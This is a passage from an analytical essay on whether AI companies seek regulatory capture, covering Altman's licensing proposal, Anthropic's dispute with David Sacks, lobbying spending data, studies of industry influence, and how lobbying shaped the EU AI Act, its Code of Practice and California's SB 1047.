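The simplest alternative explanation is that the people who run an AI company think AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes as if he does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes political institutions as very slow and says that in only four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous and advancing this fast may want a law that binds his company and its competitors, because a company that stops to test its models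 while others carry on will lose customers.

A company may also want one national rule instead of many state ones. It will then insist that the federal law preempt state laws, and may oppose a state bill while asking Congress for something similar. Or it may want protection from liability. If a developer's model helps someone commit a crime, the victims may sue, and nobody knows how the courts would treat such cases. A law could offer a safe harbour, which would give a developer a defence if it had met an official standard.

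Some companies want regulation to make their rivals do what they already do. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the right place to start is transparency legislation that applies to every frontier AI company. A developer that already publishes its safety tests would pay little to comply with such a law, and one that publishes nothing would pay more. This too would raise rivals' costs, but the rivals are other large developers. Macedoni and Weinberger cite similar work on companies that invest in clean technology and then lobby for stricter environmental rules. The public may benefit from such lobbying, as it did when DuPont came to support limits on CFCs.

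Finally, several developers may want to slow down but not dare to do so alone. A private agreement would be legally risky, because competition law restricts agreements between competitors, but a statute could bind them all. In Europe, asking for a statute may also be risky. Francisco Beneke Avila, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, argues that EU competition law allows sanctions against companies that have repeatedly tried to capture a regulator if they push for rules that restrict competition (described in the institute's *When does Lobbying Violate Competition Law?*, 2026).

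A company with any of these motives might speak in favour of regulation, but its reaction when a bill changes can help distinguish between them. If the legislature exempts small firms, a company that wanted to burden start-ups should lose interest. Removing preemption should put off a company that wanted a single national rule, and removing the safe harbour should put off one that was worried about lawsuits. A company that wanted its rivals to copy its current practice should object when the bill demands more than that practice. If a company keeps supporting a bill that has become expensive for it and offers it no protection, genuine concern about the danger becomes a much more plausible motive.

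### Altman's licence

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to withdraw a licence from a developer that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate and pleading for regulation.

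People's suspicion was understandable. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier and was ahead of nearly everyone. Besides adding a cost, a licence requirement would let the agency refuse an application or take a year to decide, and a newcomer can't get past a refusal by spending more money. Stigler thought most industries would choose this kind of control over entry if they could.

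Altman told the same hearing that new laws should not stop the work of smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers. A capability threshold would have exempted most of them at the time. But a small company would lose that exemption once its models were good enough to compete with OpenAI's, which is when OpenAI would most want it to need a licence. Capture is a policy outcome, and Congress did not create the agency Altman proposed, so his proposal was at worst an attempt at capture.

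OpenAI's later conduct complicates the argument for both sides. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and argued that the federal government should make such rules. That position is consistent with wanting one national rule. In May 2025, however, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released their models would be disastrous.

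Whether Altman had wanted licences to keep out competitors or because powerful models were dangerous, he had more reason to want them in 2025, when OpenAI had more competitors and the models were more powerful. The change of government may explain his reversal better than either motive, since the White House was by then hostile to rules of this kind. *Companies don't always oppose regulation* interprets a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz as indicating that Altman likes regulation when it limits his competitors. His reversal doesn't fit that reading very well, though it hardly proves that the original proposal was sincere.

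### Anthropic and David Sacks

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI systems were becoming. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

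Amodei replied in a public statement a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them. He also noted that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law whose main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge that Sacks actually made. A compliance cost of $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold, 40 times the share for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but a company with $500 million in revenue is not a struggling start-up. The point about customers is weaker because it covers only start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models. Anthropic might still gain from a law that hurt start-ups training competing models.

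SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Anthropic had already published a framework of its own. Its support for the law is therefore equally consistent with wanting large rivals to do the same and with genuine concern about AI. Supporting this state law doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic backs regulation only to replace state laws with a federal one, although Amodei said he would prefer a national standard.

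Sacks would also have to show that state legislators acted because of Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, offers a broader version of his theory, in which AI safety advocates play the Baptists in Yandle's story by raising public concern about AI. But it also cites a Pew survey in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25 percent rated its benefits as high. Legislators whose voters hold these views don't need Anthropic to suggest regulating AI. Anthropic might still have shaped the wording of a bill, and evidence about the wording would be much more useful than another argument about who caused the public's concern.

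The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" and Sacks responded. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others, though they are useful only if they are independent of the company they evaluate. According to the news agency ANI, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, and Elon Musk, who controls a competing developer, posted "Dario is right".

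Companies rarely welcome a plan that would raise their own costs to benefit a rival, so this reaction is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic was trying to handicap OpenAI or Musk. The plan could still suit all three, because competitors often like to compete less, and a slower race could save each of them a great deal of money on chips and training. Whether the public would lose depends on how dangerous the next models are, which Amodei and his critics disagree about.

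We can learn more from an agreement's terms than from its supporters' motives. If an agreement barred companies from going beyond the best existing model until they had passed certain tests, companies that were behind could still catch up, and the leaders would bear most of the delay. An agreement that froze every company at its current level would protect the leaders. It would also be hard to justify on safety grounds, because a company that matched a level another had already reached safely would usually add less danger than one that went beyond any existing model.

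### Do entry barriers matter when training costs billions?

Defenders of the AI companies can reply that nobody needs a law to keep start-ups out of frontier AI, because the cost of training already does. If a training run costs $1 billion, a compliance cost of $5 million adds 0.5 percent, which won't deter investors willing to put up the billion. Google and Meta are among the companies that can afford such a run, and no plausible fixed cost would stop them.

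This is a strong argument against the version of the accusation in which fixed costs keep newcomers from training the most expensive models, but it works less well for cheaper models that compete with them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A compliance cost of $5 million would nearly double that figure. Whether a law would apply to such a model depends on the threshold the legislature sets. A threshold based on capability could cover a cheap model that one based on spending would exempt.

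The argument also assumes that a company can comply by paying. A duty to monitor users would in effect ban publishing the most capable models, because no open-weight developer could meet it. Meta could easily afford a $5 million safety plan, but money would not help it comply with that duty. Anyone who suspects a frontier developer of trying to exclude rivals should therefore look at rules on licensing and open weights before the cost of paperwork.

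In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues more generally that AI safety rules are susceptible to capture, because organisations with economic interests and political power can turn regulation to their own benefit. An observer persuaded by this should start with a higher estimate. In the invented example of the strict AI bill, starting at 50 percent instead of 30 would put her estimate at 67 percent instead of 46 once the companies support the bill.

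Metcalf's argument applies to both kinds of capture, though, since a company powerful enough to distort a safety law is probably powerful enough to block one. Susceptibility to capture is a good reason to examine AI rules closely and make them hard to distort, but not to have fewer of them.

### Who gains from the accusation?

Some people reply, with some justification, that "capture" is a slogan of companies and investors who want no rules at all. An investor who opposes a safety law will get more sympathy by saying that it would let a few large companies dominate the industry than by saying that it would reduce his returns. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, before he joined the government. Many accusers are probably sincere, as Yackee's survey suggests, but they may still be unreliable.

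The reasoning that applies to a company's support for a bill also applies to an opponent's accusation. If investors who dislike a bill have a 90 percent chance of calling it captured when it is, and an 80 percent chance when it isn't, their accusation should raise an observer's estimate that the bill is captured from 30 percent to only about 33 percent. The same accusation would be much stronger evidence if it came from someone who wanted strict rules and had supported the bill until a particular clause appeared.

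Accusers can also show they are sincere by saying what change would satisfy them. Someone who opposes a testing requirement because start-ups can't afford it should be content if the law exempts start-ups or the government pays for their tests. If they oppose the amended bill just as strongly, the cost to start-ups was probably not their main objection, though they may have other good ones. Sacks attacked state regulation even though SB 53 spared small companies, but he also objected to states making their own AI rules at all, which an exemption doesn't address.

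People who favour regulation can also err by dismissing every complaint about capture as a lobbyist's trick. Companies that would lose from a clause have the strongest incentive to read it carefully, and may notice a problem its supporters missed. For example, an open-weight developer that objects to being required to withdraw dangerous models after publication is protecting its business, but it is also right that nobody could comply.

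## How do AI companies influence policy, and what has been measured?

AI companies have many ways of changing what officials do, most of them legal and some useful to the public. For the paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about which of these matter. The experts included congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers at a foundation, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

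The researchers showed the experts a table of ways industries influence governments and asked which were most relevant to AI. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews and advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, in 13. They named the capture of academic research in 10, the control of information in 9, and status and the press in 7 each.

### Lobbying, gifts and jobs

Much of lobbying is getting time with officials. The experts described private meetings, panels and dinners, and one said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House and several departments on topics including cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). OpenAI also brought up antitrust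 protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could help developers warn each other about dangers, but also agree to compete less.

Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, a company's public support for a bill is even weaker evidence of its motives than it seems. Companies also lobby through trade associations, which a congressional staffer said generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore endorse a bill under its own name while paying an association that lobbies against it. Some experts thought that an association's largest members have the most control over its position, which officials may then mistake for an industry consensus.

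Experts in only four of the interviews called gifts and donations important, but election spending has grown a great deal since those interviews. Companies can also please an administration by funding its priorities. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money to rebuild the White House ballroom, a priority of President Trump's.

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industry it regulates. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry. He then co-founded Mistral, a French AI developer, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. His lobbying is good evidence of deliberate action, and his change of position makes it more suspicious. But he may have come to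 believe that Europe needed an AI company of its own, and the French government might have wanted the provision without him.

Another expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings to prepare legislation. The second seat shows that Microsoft had access, but to tell whether it influenced policy, we would need to know what its representatives asked for and whether the senators' plans changed.

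Companies sometimes pay for technical staff in government offices that can't afford their own. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are at least sometimes less likely to attempt the most extreme kinds of regulation, which could reflect either cultural capture or good advice. The experts interviewed disagreed about whether the revolving door already mattered in early 2024. One expected it to grow once AI laws were in force, perhaps to the scale seen in the defence industry, because a company's survival could depend on how an agency interprets one line of a law.

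### Shaping what officials think about

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies officials consider. In Washington, companies regularly argue that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They also promote their own safety practices as templates for the law. Experts cited as an example Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling dangerous models. One AI ethics researcher complained that companies steer attention towards generated text and images and away from the use of their models in policing, warfare and surveillance.

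Influence through agenda-setting is very hard to test. Drafts and minutes may show who objected when a legislature considers a requirement for outside testing and then deletes it, but there is no such record if nobody ever proposed the requirement. Someone alleging capture could compare how companies behaved in places where the idea did come up, but where it didn't, officials may simply have thought of something better. Wei and colleagues themselves say that agenda-setting isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

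Control of information is a more concrete form of influence. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and developers often keep the contents of their training data secret. They can also publicise the tests and uses that make them look responsible. An official can't ask about a worrying test result if she doesn't know the test took place. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding instructions for misuse, so an accuser would need to know what a company held back and how that information would have affected the official's decision.

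Research funding gives AI companies influence partly because academics depend on them for computing power. Most universities lack enough to study the largest models, so academics work with the companies that have it and may study questions that suit those companies. One expert recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence, at an academic conference on fairness in AI, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. A large percentage had, though this evidently hadn't stopped them from being critics.

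A company can benefit from its funding without changing anybody's mind. The former congressional staffer pointed out that companies can support people who already sincerely agree with them. A researcher who compared academics' opinions before and after a grant would then find no change, even though the grant had paid for one side of an argument to be heard more often.

Status can have a similar effect without payment. One expert said that some politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" and echo the executives' views. Another described companies dismissing outside experts as old and out of date, and claiming that only people who build AI understand it. Media outlets can spread the same views through sponsored articles and events they hold with companies, although two experts said that some outlets are very hostile to technology companies. Companies can also address the public directly.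 One trade association spent $25 million on advertisements about good uses of AI.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Most of the experts feared corrosive capture, in which industry influence leads to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that entry barriers were a concern. One said that AI developers weren't trying to protect a market because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, a reason that has become much weaker since early 2024. The other said that regulatory barriers were minor compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs. Most of the experts didn't think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time.

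The counts measure what a small group of experts thought was important, so ten mentions of academic research and seven of status don't show that research funding is the stronger influence. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some of them to mention channels they would not otherwise have raised. Excluding company employees protected the study from self-serving answers but also removed the people who know most about what companies ask for. The researchers looked only for harmful influence, so the interviews don't show how often a company talked an official out of a mistake.

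Under Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, interviews like these can provide leads, but an anonymous expert's impression can't establish that a particular company changed a particular rule. An investigator could follow up on the remark about public and private positions, for instance, by comparing a company's press releases with its letters to legislators.

### What the lobbying figures show

Lobbying is the easiest channel to measure because companies disclose their spending in federal reports. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The most recent figures for Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, cover the second quarter and come from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal big tech spends more than 226000 per day*.

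| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Alphabet (Google) | April to June | $5.3 million | Issue One |
| Microsoft | April to June | About $3 million | Issue One |
| Nvidia | July to September | $2.15 million | Infobae |
| Anthropic | July to September | $2.11 million | Infobae |
| OpenAI | July to September | $1.53 million | Infobae |

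Specialist AI companies' spending on lobbying is growing quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, already records for both, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculates in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier. Meta's spending hardly changed over the same period. It was $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

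Sources disagree even on these totals. POGO puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. Nvidia's narrow lead over Anthropic in the table may therefore not mean that it spent more.

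Not all of the money is spent on AI rules, either. Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, online safety, trade and digital taxes. Bloomberg Government estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, but that can include work on selling software to the army or on chip exports. Macedoni and Weinberger also found that lobbying reports seldom show which side a company took. Anthropic outspends OpenAI and has supported some rules that other parts of the industry oppose, so higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more pressure for weak regulation.

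The number of lobbyists has similar problems. According to Issue One, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. Some worked for several of the companies at once, and few can have spent all their time on AI.

The rise in spending might also have a harmless cause. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills, by a count that POGO cites, and about half aim to reduce harms from the technology. Companies would spend more on lobbying in response to so many bills whether they wanted to undermine them, improve them or just learn what was in them, so the increase is weak evidence of capture.

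Spending is also a poor measure of influence because it need not match results. A lobbying firm that meets fifty junior staff and achieves nothing will cost more than a phone call from Sam Altman to the president. A company that officials already agree with may not need to spend much. The filings can show that a company acted deliberately, when, and on which subject, but not that it changed anything.

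The counts are even more lopsided in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists for the digital industry in 2025, up from 699 in 2023 and more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77 percent of the AI meetings registered by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry.

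Having 77 percent of the meetings gives companies many more chances to persuade officials and is a good reason to ask whom the Commission didn't hear from, but it doesn't show who was persuaded. Officials drafting technical rules may have needed to question dozens of companies with different products, while one consumer organisation could speak for millions of people. Comparing the minutes of those meetings with successive drafts of the AI Act would provide far better evidence of influence than counting the meetings.

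### Patterns in a hundred news articles

Another way to measure influence is to count reports of it. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture drawn from academic literature and the media. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances.

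The most common kinds included "narrative capture", especially the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape. This supports the view of Wei's experts that companies work hard to shape the terms of the debate. The two studies have different weaknesses, since Wei's relied on private opinions and the other on published articles.

But saying that a rule stifles innovation isn't capture. Some rules do, and a company that says so may be giving officials accurate information. An article can report that an executive complained about red tape in the week of a summit without giving any evidence that a minister listened.

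Another of the most common kinds, which Birhane and colleagues call elusion of law, covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. A developer that trains a model on pirated books may well be breaking the law, but this is regulatory capture only if the developer also influences the people who write or enforce copyright law. Including such conduct gives a fuller picture of corporate power but makes the total of 249 a poor estimate of how much regulatory capture there is.

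The choice of articles also matters. Companies and reporters gather at summits, so articles about summits probably contain more corporate statements than a random sample of AI policy would. Journalists also report conflict and scandal more readily than a routine meeting at which a company corrected a definition. The study is most useful as a catalogue of patterns. An investigator who finds one, such as a former official advising a company on a law he helped to write, can then look for the drafts and letters that would show whether it affected policy.

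### What companies put in writing

American agencies planning a regulation usually have to invite and consider public comments. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain control by submitting more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in comments in 40 federal dockets, the public files where agencies collect responses to proposed rules and requests for information.

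The researchers began with 13,698 comments. They discarded those under two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand. They then used a statistical model to compare different kinds of commenter, accounting for the length of the comment, the docket and the organisation.

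Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, according to the model's estimate. At equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

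Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right if capture means burying an agency in references. But citations are a rough measure of information, and a frontier developer's most valuable information may be impossible to cite. If a company tells an agency that its own unpublished tests found no danger, the comment contains no source, and the agency can't look the tests up. A company that controls information by keeping it secret would probably cite little.

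The figure for businesses may also be low because companies leave some of this work to trade associations, which often speak for them. Trade associations cited government sources at more than twice the rate of businesses, and legal sources at more than three times the rate. Counting the two groups separately makes the industry's written case look less well supported than it is.

Of the research works that businesses cited, 15.6 percent were their own, compared with 40.3 percent for universities. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that business commenters most often refer to their own research, which would fit the theory of information capture better. Businesses do stand out for citing their own preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, which made up 64 percent of their references to their own research. That is 75 references in total, however, and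 preprints are normal in AI research.

Self-citation depended more on the organisation than on its type. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups in general as "honest brokers" who broaden an agency's options by citing many kinds of source. This is generous, because the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, and a campaign group can cite many papers that all support its position.

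Discarding short comments removed thousands of ordinary people, so the study describes organised commenters better than the public. It also can't show whether any comment had an effect, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Even a reply from the agency would be weak evidence that a comment had changed a rule. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court.

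Comments could still become some of the best evidence of capture. They are dated and usually signed, and when a company proposes exact wording, an investigator can compare it with the agency's draft and the final rule.

### Safety groups and their funders

Opponents of AI regulation say that the most successful special interest in AI policy is a network of organisations worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The network's biggest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. That December, it reported that RAND, a large research institution, had received more than $15 million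 from Open Philanthropy that year and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

Companies use these channels too. Technology companies also pay for technical fellows in Congress, and a Horizon fellow might lean towards Open Philanthropy for the same reason that a company-funded fellow might lean towards Google. Research grants could create a similar bias. Wei was a fellow at RAND when he studied capture, and RAND's donors funded the work. Safety funders would probably welcome his finding that experts mostly fear weak rules, although the experts' view that American policy had not been captured is less convenient for them.

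The $15 million is not directly comparable with the $5.79 million in the third-quarter filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, because it covers a year of grants to one institution that researches many subjects, while the filings cover a quarter of federal lobbying. A fair comparison would set grants against what companies spend on academic research, and safety groups' lobbying against industry's. Industry is well ahead on lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the consumer group Public Citizen in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. The other 15 percent worked for safety groups, universities, unions and everyone else.

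People on the safety side sometimes exaggerate in the other direction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

Influence by a foundation isn't regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the foundation is not part of the regulated industry. The distinction is less clear when the funder also has a stake in a company in that industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so a critic could suspect him of being both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. The critic would have to show that the grants were meant to help Anthropic at the public's expense, but Open Philanthropy was concerned about AI before Anthropic was founded in 2021.

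A policy can also be bad without being captured, and voters may reasonably object to a billionaire's foundation having so much say, whatever his motives. The tests for companies apply to foundations too. Biden's order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. To show undue influence, a critic would need to explain why this requirement left the public worse off and produce evidence that officials would have left it out without RAND's help. Officials may instead have asked RAND for help because they already wanted something like it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so any influence the funders had on it did not last long.

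## What did lobbying change in the laws that passed?

Europe, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI, each weaker in some respects than an earlier draft. Companies had asked for many of the changes. Showing that their requests caused the changes is harder, but drafts, letters and final texts are dated, so we can at least check whether a request came first and then look for other explanations.

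The comparison also needs a benchmark. A reasonable one for these laws is that developers should test their most capable models for catastrophic risks before release, competent outsiders should check the results, and the government should learn of serious dangers in time to act. A change makes a law weaker if it moves the law away from this benchmark, narrower if it reduces the number of companies or models covered, and more workable if it makes a duty easier to carry out without losing protection. People who care more about discrimination or competition than about catastrophe will judge some changes differently.

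### OpenAI's white paper on the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI mainly according to how it was used. Software that sorted job applications, for example, counted as "high-risk" and had to meet strict requirements, including documentation and human oversight. The proposal set no separate requirements for general-purpose models. In 2022 European lawmakers considered treating these models as high-risk too, because customers could build high-risk products on them.

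OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper with its objections in September 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) compared the white paper with the version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That version was not yet law, but it shows which arguments had succeeded by then.

OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Parliament's version no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Instead, it set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", which are powerful models trained on large amounts of data. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the new category.

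In the white paper, OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and they dropped it. OpenAI wanted the high-risk label to exclude some uses in employment and education too, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check. Lawmakers then added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The final Act has a similar exemption for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

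In each case the request came before the change, and most accusations of capture lack even that evidence. But Google and Microsoft had been asking for lighter duties on general-purpose systems too, so OpenAI's paper may have made little difference. Officials also had a practical reason to agree, because the high-risk rules suit a product with a defined purpose, and a developer can't easily document the purpose of a model that people use for many different tasks. OpenAI says it wrote the paper because policymakers had asked for its views.

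Removing the amendment on human-like content probably made the Act more workable. Nearly everything a good language model writes could pass for human work, so the amendment would have put an AI-written holiday itinerary under the same rules as software that screens job applicants. OpenAI said the Act's separate labelling rules were enough, and the final Act does require labelling. The exemption for assistive systems narrowed the Act, and job applicants could lose real protection if recruiters rarely look past the software's advice.

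Whether dropping the high-risk presumption weakened the Act depends on which draft we compare it with. The final Act imposed fewer duties on developers of general-purpose AI than the strictest 2022 proposals would have, but more than the Commission's original text, which imposed none.

### Mistral and the fight over foundation models

Parliament's version would have required every developer of a foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks and involve independent experts in evaluating the model. The member states' governments also had to agree to the Act, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against these rules. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

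Mistral, the French developer, wanted much the same. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that month that the Act should regulate products, not the models underneath them. Cédric O, a former minister and Mistral co-founder, had warned that strict rules for foundation models could kill the company. In June he had also helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives of European companies said that Parliament's version would endanger Europe's competitiveness. O and Mensch both sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI, which gave them opportunities to make their case.

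In December, Parliament and the governments agreed on two tiers of rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer that breaks the rules can face a fine of €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

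The deal was narrower than Parliament's version because the duty to evaluate now applied only to the most powerful models, and the models Mistral had published by then were well below the threshold. Open-weight models without systemic risk were also exempt from much of the documentation. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said industry had tried to broaden the open-source exemption and raise the compute threshold, both of which would have exempted more models from the stricter rules. The deal was also weaker, because the Act lets developers of systemic-risk models choose between internal and external testing. For preventing catastrophe, losing the independent experts probably mattered more than excluding smaller models.

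Yet the companies and the three governments lost on their main demand, which was for codes without penalties. The law that passed imposed binding duties with large fines.

It is unclear how much Mistral's lobbying affected the French and German positions. The French government wanted a European rival to OpenAI, and the German government had a domestic developer, Aleph Alpha, to protect. Both might have taken the same position if Mistral had never lobbied them.

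In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new model whose weights it did not publish. Several members of Parliament were angry because they had heard for months that lighter rules would help an independent, open European company compete with American companies. The partnership made that argument look worse, but it doesn't show whether French ministers had believed it the previous November.

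### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models in broad terms, so the Commission asked a group of independent experts to write a code explaining how to meet them. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025. Nearly a thousand organisations and individuals took part. The model developers also had their own workshops with the experts chairing the drafting, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised as privileged access. The workshops may have been useful, since nobody else knew how the companies tested their models, but they gave the companies more chances than other participants had to explain what they couldn't or wouldn't do.

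Early drafts of the code included large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of risks they only had to consider, and the final code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This made the code much weaker as a protection for civil rights, but it changed little for preventing catastrophes and may have helped developers concentrate on them. Companies had complained that the list was too broad, but anyone who read "systemic risk" in the Act to mean catastrophe could have made the same complaint.

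The final code restored part of what Parliament had lost in 2023. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The exceptions are easy to defend because competent evaluators are scarce, but a company could easily abuse them since it has some control over how hard it looks. Even so, any company that wanted the code to require no outside evaluation failed to achieve that.

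Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all three chapters, while xAI signed only the one on safety and security. Meta must still comply with the Act, and has to find another way to show that it does.

Most of the leading companies signed the code, but this is little evidence for or against capture. They might have signed because they had weakened the code, because they were already doing most of what it required, or because signing was the simplest way to satisfy the Commission. In July 2025 Mistral joined Airbus, ASML and other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, including its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those rules took effect on 2 August, although the EU later postponed the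 Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 came closer to the benchmark than any law California has passed since. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. It required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it from release if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. According to a summary by the California Legislature, it also required them to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 and show the attorney general the full report on request.

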